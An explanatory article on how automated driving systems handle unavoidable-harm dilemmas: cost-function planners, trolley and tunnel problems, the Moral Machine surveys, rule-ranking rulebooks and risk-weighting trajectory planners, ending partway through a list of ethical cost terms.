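# How self-driving cars handle unavoidable harm: programmed values, a ban on weighing people, or avoiding the dilemma

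## Unavoidable crashes and the three strategies

A self-driving car steers, accelerates and brakes by computer, at least on some roads and for part of the trip. Engineers call the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task an automated driving system. Companies promote these systems mainly on safety, since human drivers sometimes drink, text or fall asleep. But a car at city speed still needs room to stop, and people sometimes step off the kerb without looking, so some crashes will happen whatever the car does. A few of these will involve a dilemma, a situation in which the car has more than one option and every option will probably harm someone.

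Designers and lawmakers have three broad strategies for dilemmas. They can write moral values into the software, so that it ranks or weights the people at risk. They can forbid the software to compare people and limit it to technical measures such as braking. Or they can make the car drive so cautiously that dilemmas seldom arise, and leave the remaining cases without a rule.

The question matters most for cars that drive without constant human supervision, which are those at level 3 and above on the six-level scale from the standards body SAE International. At level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, and the human may look away but must take over on request (Poszler, 2024, *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems*). At level 4, which includes driverless taxis, nobody has to take over as long as the car stays within its permitted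 area and conditions.

### How driving software chooses

The classic design is a chain of modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a version in which cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) supply the raw data. Perception software detects and classifies the objects around the car and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction software forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds. The trajectory planner then compares the paths and speeds the car could follow and picks one, and control software turns the result into steering, throttle and brake commands.

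To pick one trajectory over another, the planner needs a score for each. Engineers supply it with a cost function, a formula in which the lowest total wins. A very simple one looks like this:

cost = (a × risk) + (b × discomfort) + (c × delay)

Risk here is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, and a, b and c are weights that the engineers set. The car passes a row of parked vans slowly if a is large and faster if c is large. By setting the weights, the engineers judge how much danger is acceptable to save a minute. Poszler places the ethics of driving in this module because the planner determines how much space each road user gets in ordinary driving as well as whom the car hits in an emergency. The philosopher Patrick Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, adds that no experiment can reveal the right weights, so people have to choose them and,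 ideally, agree on them.

Much of the industry has since moved from hand-written modules to learned ones. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that in 2024 Tesla replaced thousands of lines of rules with a single neural network that maps camera images to driving commands. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, gave a reason that applies directly to dilemmas. In a talk quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, he said the old modular code was easier to debug, "but what we found out was that codifying human values was really difficult." The robotaxi company Waymo has also switched to a few large learned models, but its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard layer that tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law.

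The weights remain when a network learns to drive, because somebody chooses the size of each reward used in training. Engineers commonly train such a network first to imitate competent human drivers and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for results such as wider safety margins or a smoother ride. But the weights are harder to find afterwards. Kapse (2026) points out in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* that engineers can trace a malfunction in a modular system to the module that caused it. With a single network they often can't, which is a problem for a regulator who wants to know whether a car favours one kind of person over another.

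### A child, a cyclist and twelve metres of road

Suppose a car with one passenger is travelling at 50 km/h when a child steps out 12 m ahead. A cyclist is riding in the adjacent lane. The system takes 0.2 seconds to detect the child and apply the brakes, which then slow the car at 8 m/s², equivalent to hard braking on a dry road.

- Speed: 50 km/h is 13.89 m/s.
- Distance covered during the delay: 13.89 × 0.2 = 2.78 m.
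- Distance covered while braking to a stop: 13.89² ÷ (2 × 8) = 12.06 m.
- Total: about 14.8 m.

The car is nearly 3 m short. To find the speed at which it reaches the child, subtract the delay distance from the 12 m, which leaves 9.22 m of actual braking:

- Speed at impact, squared: 13.89² − (2 × 8 × 9.22) = 45.4.
- Speed at impact: √45.4 = 6.7 m/s, or about 24 km/h.

The episode lasts about 1.1 seconds. By then, braking has removed roughly three quarters of the car's kinetic energy, so the collision does the child much less harm. On a wet road, where braking might slow the car at only 5 m/s², the same calculation gives an impact speed of about 36 km/h.

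The car could instead steer around the child, assuming there is just enough room. It would then enter the cyclist's lane, where it might hit the cyclist, and a violent swerve at that speed might also injure the passenger. The planner can only estimate how likely either injury is.

A human driver in the same situation would need time to react, which Lin puts at one to two seconds in a typical accident. Even with a one-second reaction, the car travels 13.9 m before the brakes come on, so it hits the child at the full 50 km/h. Nobody would say this driver preferred the cyclist to the child, or call it a preference if the driver had swerved and hit the cyclist instead. Lin observes that a person who reacts badly in a split second is unlikely to be prosecuted for that alone, because the reaction involved no forethought or malice.

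Programmers can't excuse their decisions as reflexes, because they make them in advance and without urgent time pressure. Their instructions will also run in every car of the fleet. Lin called this "pre-scripting the accident" in an interview on the website of Stanford CIS, the university's Center for Internet and Society. This remains true of the most modern designs. Waymo's cars carry a vision-language model, a network that can reason about unusual scenes such as a police officer waving traffic past a wreck, but Waymo concedes that such models are too slow for real-time control, so they can't help in the 1.1 seconds available. People have to build any judgement into the car's behaviour beforehand, through a formula or through training.

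Two obvious ways to dodge this responsibility are to hand control back to the human or simply to brake in every emergency. Handing back control takes too long, since in some of the simulator experiments Lin cites, drivers who had been reading or napping needed up to 40 seconds to regain a grasp of the situation. Lin objects to the braking rule because slamming on the brakes may be the more dangerous option on a wet road or with a lorry close behind. He distrusts the reply that braking works in the great majority of cases as "morality by math". The reply deserves more credit than he gives it, because the rule is easy to understand and, in the example, braking helps the child a lot and puts nobody new in danger.

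Still, "always brake" is also a decision made in advance. Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, writes that programming for a crash becomes an ethical matter when the car has more than one option and different options put different people at risk. Both conditions hold in the case of the child and the cyclist. He compares believing that designers need no plan for such cases to believing that the Titanic needed no lifeboats.

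### Trolleys and tunnels

Writers on self-driving cars usually use the trolley problem to discuss unavoidable crashes. This thought experiment is older than the technology and had a different purpose.

The trolley problem comes from Philippa Foot's 1967 essay on abortion, *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. Foot was examining a Catholic principle that a person may sometimes knowingly cause a harm that it would be wrong to intend. She imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one track, where five men are working, to another, where one man is working. She compared him with a judge who can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases, one death would save five people. Foot wanted to know why most people say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, yet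 are appalled by the idea of the judge framing an innocent man.

Her answer distinguished negative duties, which are duties not to injure people, from positive duties, which are duties to help them. The driver's negative duties conflict, because he will kill someone on either track, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge has to weigh a positive duty to help the hostages against a negative duty not to kill an innocent man, and negative duties are generally stricter.

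The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named the puzzle in 1976, when she replaced the judge with a surgeon who could cut up one healthy person to save five patients. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) challenged Foot's answer with a case in which the driver has fainted and a passer-by is standing at a switch. The passer-by would kill one person by throwing the switch but would only let five die by doing nothing, so by Foot's reasoning he should leave it alone. Thomson thought he may throw it. She suggested that one difference between the two cases is that the surgeon needs the victim. He could save no one if the healthy man vanished, whereas the passer-by could still divert the trolley if the man on the side track vanished. She found this explanation too simple as well, and in later work she reversed her view and denied that the passer-by may act.

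Lillehammer explains in *The Trolley Problem*, a collection of essays, that the trolley problem properly arises only when two cases with the same number of deaths draw opposite verdicts. The problem is to explain these human judgements. Foot and Thomson were not writing instructions for a machine, and after half a century the philosophers who work on the problem still disagree about the explanation.

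Some of their distinctions do carry over, though they don't settle what the car should do. A moving car resembles Foot's tram more than Thomson's switch, because the car itself is the threat. Whichever way it goes, its makers' product injures someone, so they cannot argue that they merely failed to rescue that person. It would also be wrong to argue that a car that swerves uses the cyclist as the surgeon uses the healthy man, since swerving would save the child just as well if the lane were empty.

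Nyholm, drawing on work with Jilles Smids, lists three features of trolley cases that carry over poorly to traffic. Trolley cases include only a handful of morally relevant facts, while real traffic is messy. They set aside legal and moral responsibility, which is among the first things people ask about after a crash. They also treat outcomes as certain, while a car's planner works with probabilities. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, puts the most emphasis on this last difference. She expects driving software to use a model in which the system never knows its surroundings completely, holds a set of probabilities about them, and chooses each action for its expected reward over a whole sequence of further actions. Such software would face a dilemma as part of a series of choices. A second before the child appeared, the planner had already chosen a speed of 50 km/h and a position in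 the lane.

That weakens Lin's phrase about scripting, because engineers set general objectives rather than writing responses to particular scenes, such as one with a child, a cyclist and 12 m of road. The car's behaviour in such a scene follows from those objectives, sometimes in ways the engineers did not foresee. Roff concludes that the choice of objectives deserves the attention that trolley problems have been getting. She also notes that training a car on thousands of simulated trolley cases would not help unless someone already knew the right answers. Lin still defends thought experiments. He points out that biologists send spiders into orbit to learn how weightlessness affects their webs, and that the experiment is still valid even though spiders do not live there. Both Roff and Lin can be right, because an artificial case can show that a cost function contains a value judgement and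 still be a poor guide to what that judgement should be.

In *An ethical dilemma* (Robohub, 2014), Jason Millar, who taught robot ethics at Carleton University in Canada, described a variation on the trolley problem. A self-driving car on a one-lane mountain road is about to enter a narrow tunnel when a child runs out, trips, and falls across the entrance. The car can kill the child, or it can hit the tunnel wall and kill its passenger. Millar called this the tunnel problem. He cared less about which of the two should die than about who has the authority to decide, a question that Foot and Thomson had no reason to ask.

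Millar argued that the designer often should not decide what the car does in the tunnel case. For the passenger, it is an end-of-life decision, and in medicine such decisions belong to the patient. A doctor who imposes treatment without consent is being paternalistic, and by the same reasoning so is a company whose design settles the tunnel case for all its customers. Millar proposed asking owners only where the moral stakes are high enough, much as hospitals seek consent for surgery but not for every small procedure.

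The medical comparison is flawed because a patient who refuses chemotherapy risks her own life, whereas a passenger who tells the car to drive on risks the life of a child who has not consented. Nyholm recounts that Lin called adjustable settings a "terrible idea" because some people would choose on racist grounds. The philosophers Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that everyone would be safer if all cars followed the same settings. Nyholm suggests a compromise in which the law sets limits and owners may choose more altruistic settings within them. Although Millar's answer is weak, his question of who should decide remains. If neither the designer nor the passenger has clear authority, lawmakers have to say who does or make that authority unnecessary.

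### The three strategies

In explicit value programming, designers write a ranking or weighting of moral values into the driving software, and the planner applies it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planner estimates that braking poses a 0.30 risk to the child, while swerving poses a 0.20 risk to the cyclist and a 0.05 risk to the passenger. If everyone's risk counts equally, swerving has a total risk of 0.25, so the car swerves. If the designers hold that a person who was in no danger deserves extra protection, they might multiply the cyclist's risk by 1.5. The weighted total for swerving is then 0.35, so the car brakes.

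Engineers therefore have to choose weights they can defend in public, and lawmakers have to approve those weights or let each company choose its own. The public has to reach some agreement on the weights and then live among cars that act on them. The Moral Machine, an online survey about whose lives a car should spare, was meant to find such agreement. The public may also reject a company's choice. In 2016 a Mercedes representative said that the company's cars would always put their occupants first, and he took it back after an outcry. Even minimising harm has odd results. Lin describes a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. A harm-minimising car would aim at the rider who took the precaution of wearing a helmet, because that rider is more likely to survive.

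Cases like that one make the second strategy, forbidding evaluation, attractive. Under this strategy, the software may not compare people's worth and may respond to danger only with technical measures such as braking and permitted swerving. German law bans weighing people by personal characteristics. The moral case for a ban rests on discrimination. If a car must hit either an eight-year-old girl or an eighty-year-old woman, Lin argues, choosing by age is the kind of discrimination that the engineers' own professional code prohibits, even if sparing the girl feels natural.

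A ban on weighing people leaves the cost function in place and restricts what may enter it. Engineers must then keep personal characteristics out of the planner's scoring. This is difficult because they have good reason to make perception software recognise children, who move less predictably than adults, and must make sure that this information improves the forecast without changing how much the person counts. Lawmakers have to define "evaluation". Age and sex fall within it, but it is less clear whether wearing a helmet does, or the number of people in each path. In Lin's own variation, with ten or a hundred pedestrians ahead of the car and one to the side, refusing to count people begins to look worse than counting them. The public must accept that a car will sometimes do what almost no onlooker would have wanted, because the law barred it from using the fact that mattered to them.

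Risk minimisation focuses on the seconds before the dilemma. Engineers program cautious speed, distance and braking to keep the car out of such situations, and they write no rule for choosing between victims. If the car in the example had been travelling 6 km/h slower, at 44 km/h, with the same delay and the same brakes, it would have stopped just short of the child without endangering the cyclist, an outcome that no ranking of lives could have produced.

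Avoiding the dilemma through caution requires engineers to judge where a child might step out, and to slow the car for many children who never do. Lawmakers must decide how much caution to demand and how much remaining danger to tolerate, and the public gets slower trips and more sudden braking. Caution also can't prevent every unavoidable crash. Had the child stepped out 8 m ahead, the car would have needed to be doing 35 km/h or less to stop in time, and at some distance any speed above a crawl is too fast. A car built on this strategy alone will still brake or swerve in that situation, but the choice between child and cyclist will depend on weights and training that people settled on for other purposes.

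## The Moral Machine survey of which lives to spare

Programming explicit values into a car requires values that the public will accept, and psychologists have used surveys to look for them. The best known is the Moral Machine, a website where millions of people chose whom a car with failed brakes should kill. It followed a smaller set of surveys, which suggested that cars programmed to sacrifice their owners would be hard to sell.

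### Cars for other people to buy

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys of US residents for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), and *Science* published the results in 2016. They recruited participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them 25 cents each.

In the first survey, 182 people considered a car that must either kill ten pedestrians or sacrifice its only passenger, and 76% thought sacrificing the passenger was more moral. They also rated how cars ought to be programmed, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise deaths), and the median answer was 85. In the second survey, average approval of sacrificing the passenger was 23% when it would save only one pedestrian, and it rose with the number of people saved.

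The researchers then asked people which cars they would buy. In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding with someone else, in some cases a family member. On average they still rated sacrificing the passengers as moral. But on a scale of 1 to 100, their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and their relative was 19, against 50 for a car that protected its passengers. In the fourth survey, people divided 100 points among several crash algorithms. The algorithm that killed its own passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but 33 as a program for a car they would buy themselves.

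Bonnefon and his co-authors call this a social dilemma, meaning a situation in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each person is tempted not to. Governments often solve such problems by law, for example by requiring vaccination before school. But a law requiring the sacrifice was unpopular too, and average support for enforcing it stayed below the midpoint of the scale even when the sacrifice would save ten people. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a car fell from 59 without such a law to 21 with it.

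Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that a law requiring cars to minimise deaths could increase deaths by delaying a safer technology. In a hypothetical case where self-driving cars prevented 1,000 deaths a year and the rule prevented five more, even a one-month delay would lead to about 83 deaths, as many as the rule would prevent in almost 17 years.

The direction of these results is more believable than their size. Nobody could buy a self-driving car in 2015, and even the car that protected its passengers scored only 50. The researchers warn that they measured opinions at the very beginning of a new public issue and that those opinions may not last.

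### Forty million forced choices

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan then joined a larger team that built the Moral Machine and launched it in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by more than two million people in 233 countries and territories.

Visitors to the Moral Machine website saw two pictures of the same brake failure. In one, the car stayed on course and killed one group, and in the other, it swerved and killed another. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each group had one to five characters, drawn from a set of 20 that included a baby, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. Of the 13 dilemmas in a session, one was entirely random and the other 12 tested six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each: humans or pets, more or fewer characters, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit, and high or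 low social status. The site also randomly varied whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and which group would die if the car stayed on course.

This randomisation let the team separate the effects of the nine factors. One can learn little from a single click, because the visitor may have spared a group for its youth, its size or its obedience to the traffic lights. Over millions of clicks, the other factors balance out, so the team could measure the effect of age by subtracting how often people spared old characters from how often they spared young ones. This difference, which statisticians call an average marginal component effect, was 0.49 for age. Since one of the two groups had to die, that corresponds to sparing the young about three times in four.

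The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. People most often spared the baby, the little girl, the little boy and the pregnant woman. Preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for letting the car stay on course were weak. About 490,000 visitors also answered questions about their sex, age, income, education, politics and religion, and none of these traits reversed any preference.

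Countries differed more. The researchers took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and had an algorithm group those with similar preferences. It produced three clusters:

- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern cluster contains East Asian countries such as Japan and Taiwan along with Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Its preference for sparing the young was much weaker.
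- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. It showed a stronger preference for sparing the young, women and the fit, and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets.

These are mostly differences of degree, but they would matter to a company that had to turn them into weights. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, asks whether manufacturers would need a separate version of the software for each country. (He works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz and wrote the article as a doctoral student.)

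Awad and colleagues admit that their respondents chose to take part and may not represent their countries. They defend the data by pointing out that the results match what researchers already knew about cultures, such as that the more a country differs culturally from the United States, the more its answers tend to differ from American ones. The dilemmas also assume certainty, as trolley cases do, and this is harder to defend. Every victim is certain to die, the car never mistakes a child for an adult, and nobody asked respondents whether a 30% risk to a child outweighs a 50% risk to a pensioner.

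### Turning the answers into a vote

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) recounts that, according to Awad, the experiment's purpose was purely descriptive. But in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), he, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and other colleagues proposed another use for the data, in which a car would settle a dilemma by holding an instant election among models of the voters. They meant it as a last resort, for when every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law doesn't dictate an answer.

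The first of the researchers' four steps is to collect comparisons of possible outcomes. They used about 18 million comparisons made by 1.3 million people on the Moral Machine, and described each outcome by 23 features, such as the number of girls in a group and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

The second step is to build a model of each voter. The model gives every feature a weight and adds up the weighted features to get a score for each outcome. People are inconsistent, so the model treats the score as a tendency:

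probability of preferring outcome A to outcome B = Φ(score of A − score of B)

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the voter is as likely to pick A as B. If A's score is higher by 1, the voter picks A about 84% of the time. The computer searches for the weights that make the voter's answers most probable.

The third step averages the weights over all voters, because a car has no time to run a million models in an emergency. In the fourth step, the car scores each outcome with the average weights and picks the one with the highest score. In an invented example, the average weights are −1.0 for each adult killed, −1.4 for each child killed, and +0.3 if the victims were crossing illegally.

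- Stay on course and kill a child who is crossing legally: −1.4.
- Swerve and kill an adult who is crossing illegally: −1.0 + 0.3 = −0.7.

The car swerves. If two adults were crossing illegally, swerving would score −1.7, so the car would stay on course and kill the child.

Nobody counts ballots in this system, but Noothigattu and colleagues use a theorem to justify calling it a vote. In their model, the outcome with the highest average score also wins, or ties for first place, under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never penalises an option for gaining support. Many common rules meet these conditions, including simple plurality. The theorem reduces the election to a weighted sum, which is a cost function with the sign reversed, so the proposal is close to an ordinary planner whose weights come from the public.

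But the public did not choose the features. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) uses race as an example, noting that leaving it out of the data is itself an ethical choice. Voters also could not ask for a feature to be dropped. Suppose two voters give a person's sex a weight of zero and a third gives sparing women a weight of 0.9. The average is 0.3, so the car always kills the man when it must choose between one man and one woman who are otherwise alike, even though two of the three voters thought sex should make no difference.

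In 3,000 trial dilemmas, the system's average weights picked the same winner as a much slower count of the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options, and 95.1% with ten. This shows that averaging is a good shortcut, but not that the models match the voters, who had given only about 14 answers each. In a simulation with artificial voters, even 30 answers each led to the right winner only 84.3% of the time. The system's designers expect much of this error to cancel out across so many people. They also concede that the choice of features is contentious, and ask whether gender and profession should decide who lives.

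### Allowing people to refuse the choice

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that some of the Moral Machine's results came from forcing people to choose. They recruited about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain and split them into two groups. One group had to choose whom the car should kill, and its answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. The other could also say that the car should treat both lives equally. Of the people forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

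In a reply printed with the article, the Moral Machine team objected that the first two options used the word "kill" and the third did not. They argued that one could just as accurately describe equal treatment as indiscriminately killing children and elderly people. Bigman and Gray had partly dealt with this in a second study of 843 Americans, where the third option was to decide who lives and who dies without considering the feature in question. Most people still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%), social status (84.7%) and age (61.1%), but 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

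A plausible explanation for the exception is that crossing on a red light is something a person does, while age is not. Some people may think that whoever created the danger should bear more of it. But children often create the danger. In the earlier example, the child who steps into the road has probably broken a rule and the cyclist hasn't, so a car that favoured both the young and the law-abiding would have conflicting instructions.

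After judging 13 dilemmas, about 585,000 visitors to the Moral Machine used sliders to show how much each factor should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. On social status, the most common answer was the midpoint, although the same people had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas. On age, most still favoured the young. However, each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, which may have pulled the answers towards those choices.

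"Treat them equally" also doesn't tell the car what to do. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, prefer the word "impartiality", which only rules out certain reasons. A car that ignores age still needs a rule for where to go, so they gave 102 people a third option that specified whether the car would stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim from one crash to the next. Staying on course was the most popular of these rules. Most people remained impartial about gender and status, but not about age.

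| Study | What the third option said | Chose it for age |
|---|---|---|
| Bigman and Gray, first study | Treat both lives equally | 77.3% |
| Bigman and Gray, second study | Decide without considering age | 61.1% |
| Paulo and colleagues | Stay on course, choose at random or alternate | 41.2% |

The samples differ and the last one is small, so wording may not explain the whole drop. Still, fewer people chose impartiality on age as researchers described it more concretely. Public opinion looks fairly settled on gender and status, but on age a government could get the majority it wanted by choosing how to word the question.

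### From preference to policy

Even a perfect survey would show only what people prefer, which may not be what is right. Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The results might have shown a racial bias, but nobody would take that as a reason to build racist cars. The actual data show a milder bias. People in countries with more economic inequality had a stronger preference for sparing high-status characters, so a car programmed with local values would favor high-status people more where inequality is already greater.

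Awad and colleagues give a practical reason for ethicists to know what the public thinks. If citizens reject the ethics of self-driving cars, they won't buy the cars or tolerate them on the roads, and the ethicists' work will have been useless. That is a good reason to study public opinion, but it doesn't show that the public is right, and Awad and colleagues don't claim that the public should have the last word.

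Paulo and Kirchmair (2025), in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, try to give public opinion a limited role. Their method, as Hölzer's review of the book describes it, adapts a procedure by the philosophers Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane. It first filters out preferences that come from bias or a badly designed survey, then compares the rest with the main moral theories. A policy gains more support the better it fits both the remaining preferences and the theories. If the result is unclear, the method uses human rights to decide.

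Paulo and Kirchmair use age as their test case. The Moral Machine's visitors favoured the young, while most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted young and old treated equally. Moral theories disagree as well. A utilitarian, who wants to produce the most good overall, would save the young because they have more life ahead of them, but a follower of Kant would refuse to rank people by personal features. Human rights law includes a duty not to discriminate, which in most jurisdictions covers age, so Paulo and Kirchmair conclude that the car should ignore age, as German law already requires.

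They find public opinion much clearer on whether to save the larger group. The book reports that 81.6% of people wanted to do so even when they could choose equal treatment. Hölzer suspects that the figures were reversed and that 81.6% chose equality. He is probably mistaken, since the Moral Machine team, discussing the same research, named saving more lives as the only question on which equal treatment was not the most common answer.

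The method answers the crudest form of the objection, because popularity alone can't turn a prejudice into policy. But Hölzer points out that it doesn't specify how much public support makes up for a weak fit with moral theory. He also doubts that human rights add an independent reason, since the Kantian had already ruled out discrimination. Another problem is that the method uses rights only as a tie-breaker. If 95% of people wanted to save the young, the result might no longer count as unclear, and the right to equal treatment would never come into play. If rights should prevail even then, they work as a veto, and the survey could not have changed the answer on age.

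### The ethical knob

Another response to disagreement is to let each owner choose. In 2017 the legal scholars Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed an "ethical knob", a control that users would set in advance. At one end the car would favour other people, at the other its passengers, and in the middle it would count everyone equally. The proposal resembles Millar's suggestion that owners should decide the tunnel case, but it covers crashes in general.

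In a planner, the knob could set the weight on the passenger's risk. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the car swerved because the total risk to the cyclist and the passenger (0.20 + 0.05) was lower than the 0.30 risk to the child. If the owner counts the passenger's risk three times, that total rises to 0.35, so the car brakes and the child bears the risk. The car's choice changes at a weight of 2, but the owner could not know this in advance because the threshold depends on the risks in each crash.

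The knob lets people follow their own consciences, but it would bring back the whole social dilemma. If people buy cars as they said they would in 2015, most will set the knob to protect themselves and hope that everyone else sets it to protect others. Bonnefon and colleagues also asked whether a buyer who knowingly picks one version of a moral algorithm is responsible for the harm it causes.

Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, would not allow the choice. He argues that private individuals may make life-and-death decisions only in emergencies, such as when their own lives are at stake, and that choosing a setting in advance is not an emergency. He applies the same argument to manufacturers and concludes that the law has to decide. A supporter of the knob could reply that the passenger's life will be at stake in the crash, though so will the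 lives of strangers who, like the child in Millar's tunnel, had no say in the setting.

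## Planners that rank rules or weigh risks

Engineers have to express a car's values, whoever chooses them, in a form that a trajectory planner can compute many times a second. They can rank rules, so that the planner breaks a less important rule to keep a more important one, or they can assign a number to each person's risk and add the numbers up. The developer nuTonomy used rankings in its cars, and researchers in Munich built a well-known planner that adds up risks.

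### Rules in order of priority

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how nuTonomy specified its cars' behaviour. A rule is a formula that scores a possible outcome by how badly it violates a norm, with zero for full compliance. The norm can come from traffic law, ethics or local driving habits.

Censi and colleagues score how badly the car breaks each rule because they expect it to break rules sometimes. If a speed-limit rule gave 1 to all speeding and 0 to everything else, a car that had to exceed the limit would get the same score however fast it went. They instead score the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone still slows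 down as much as possible. They don't forbid any outcome, because sometimes every outcome is terrible and the car still has to do something.

A rulebook is a set of such rules in order of priority. Outcome A is at least as good as outcome B if, for every rule on which A does worse, A does better on some higher-ranked rule. When every rule is ranked against every other, the planner compares two outcomes on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie.

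Here is a small example, adapted from theirs. A van has stopped in the car's lane, and the planner has four possible paths.

| Path | Stuck behind the van | Too close to the van | Leaves the lane | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay behind the van | Yes | Yes | No | Shortest |
| B: squeeze past within the lane | No | Yes | No | Second shortest |
| C: go around, crossing the line | No | No | Yes | Third shortest |
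| D: go around in a wider arc | No | No | Yes | Longest |

Suppose the rules, in order of priority, are to avoid getting stuck, keep a safe distance, stay in the lane and take a short path. A leaves the car stuck and B passes too close to the van, so the car rejects both. C and D both leave the lane, but C is shorter, so the car takes C. If the designers rank staying in the lane above keeping a safe distance, the car takes B and squeezes past the van.

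The designers can also leave the two middle rules unranked. A still loses and C still beats D, but the rulebook no longer determines whether B or C is better. Censi and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a regulator could fix the few priorities it cares about and leave the rest to manufacturers. They prove that a manufacturer can then add more priorities, or a new rule at the bottom, without reversing any preference the regulator fixed.

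They also simulated an unavoidable collision. Two vehicles appear about 12 m ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 m/s (34 km/h), one in each lane, and both move towards it at 1 m/s. The researchers limited the braking to 3.5 m/s², so the car can't stop in time. When a single rule scored every collision by the speed at impact, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. The researchers then split the rule in two and gave avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault priority over avoiding those someone else causes. The car then stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side, at what works out to about 15 km/h. Censi and colleagues say this ordering captures the idea behind Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal model of how a car can avoid causing accidents.

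The same ordering would settle the case of the child and the cyclist. The car would brake, because it would be at fault if it swerved into the cyclist's lane and probably not if it braked and hit the child. Nobody would have to decide whether the child or the cyclist matters more. But the car would also brake if braking would kill the child and swerving would only bruise the cyclist, because in a strict ranking the smallest violation of a higher rule is worse than the largest violation of a lower one.

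Designers can soften the ranking by giving two rules equal rank and combining them in a weighted sum. Censi and colleagues do this in another simulation, where the car must change lanes near a junction. The car's path depends on the constant they use in the sum. So a rulebook can reduce the number of weights engineers must choose, but it may not eliminate them all.

nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. Its engineers estimated that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals", in about a dozen priority groups.

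### Adding up risks

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that weighs risks instead of ranking rules. The planner assigns a risk to each road user and combines the risks in one cost function. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2023, and Geisslinger extended it in his doctoral dissertation.

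Ten times a second, the planner generates a set of trajectories for the next two seconds by varying the car's speed and its position across the road. For each trajectory, it calculates every road user's risk as the probability of a collision (p) times the harm (H), which ranges from 0 to 1. A neural network forecasts where each road user will go, with a bell-shaped spread of uncertainty around the most likely position. The planner calculates p from how much of that spread overlaps the car's planned position. Both p and H change along the trajectory, so the planner uses the highest value of p × H.

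The harm model starts with the change in velocity that a road user A would suffer in a collision with B:

Δv of A = [m_B ÷ (m_A + m_B)] × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle of the collision. The square root is the speed of one party relative to the other, and the fraction makes the change in velocity larger for the lighter party. Suppose a 1,500 kg car hits an almost stationary 30 kg child at 6.7 m/s, as in the earlier braking example. The child's velocity changes by 6.6 m/s and the car's by only 0.13 m/s.

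A second formula turns this change into harm:

H = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

This is an S-shaped curve that rises towards 1 as Δv grows. The researchers fitted the constants to US crash records, so that H is the probability of an injury that doctors would rate as serious or worse. They fitted one curve for people inside vehicles, where c_area depends on which side takes the impact, and another for vulnerable road users, meaning pedestrians, cyclists and others without a vehicle body to protect them. They left out property damage and personal characteristics such as age and sex.

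Four ethical principles then enter the cost function as terms, where n is the number of road users:

- Total risk, which the researchers call the Bayes principle: J_B = (sum of all R) ÷ n.
- Equality: J_E is the average difference in risk between each pair of road users.
- Maximin, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls about giving priority to the worst-off: J_M = (highest H)^γ. This term ignores probability, so the researchers use the exponent γ, which is at least 1, to scale it down.
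- Responsibility: J_R = sum of r × R, where r runs from 0 to just under 1 and is higher for people who bear more responsibility for the danger.

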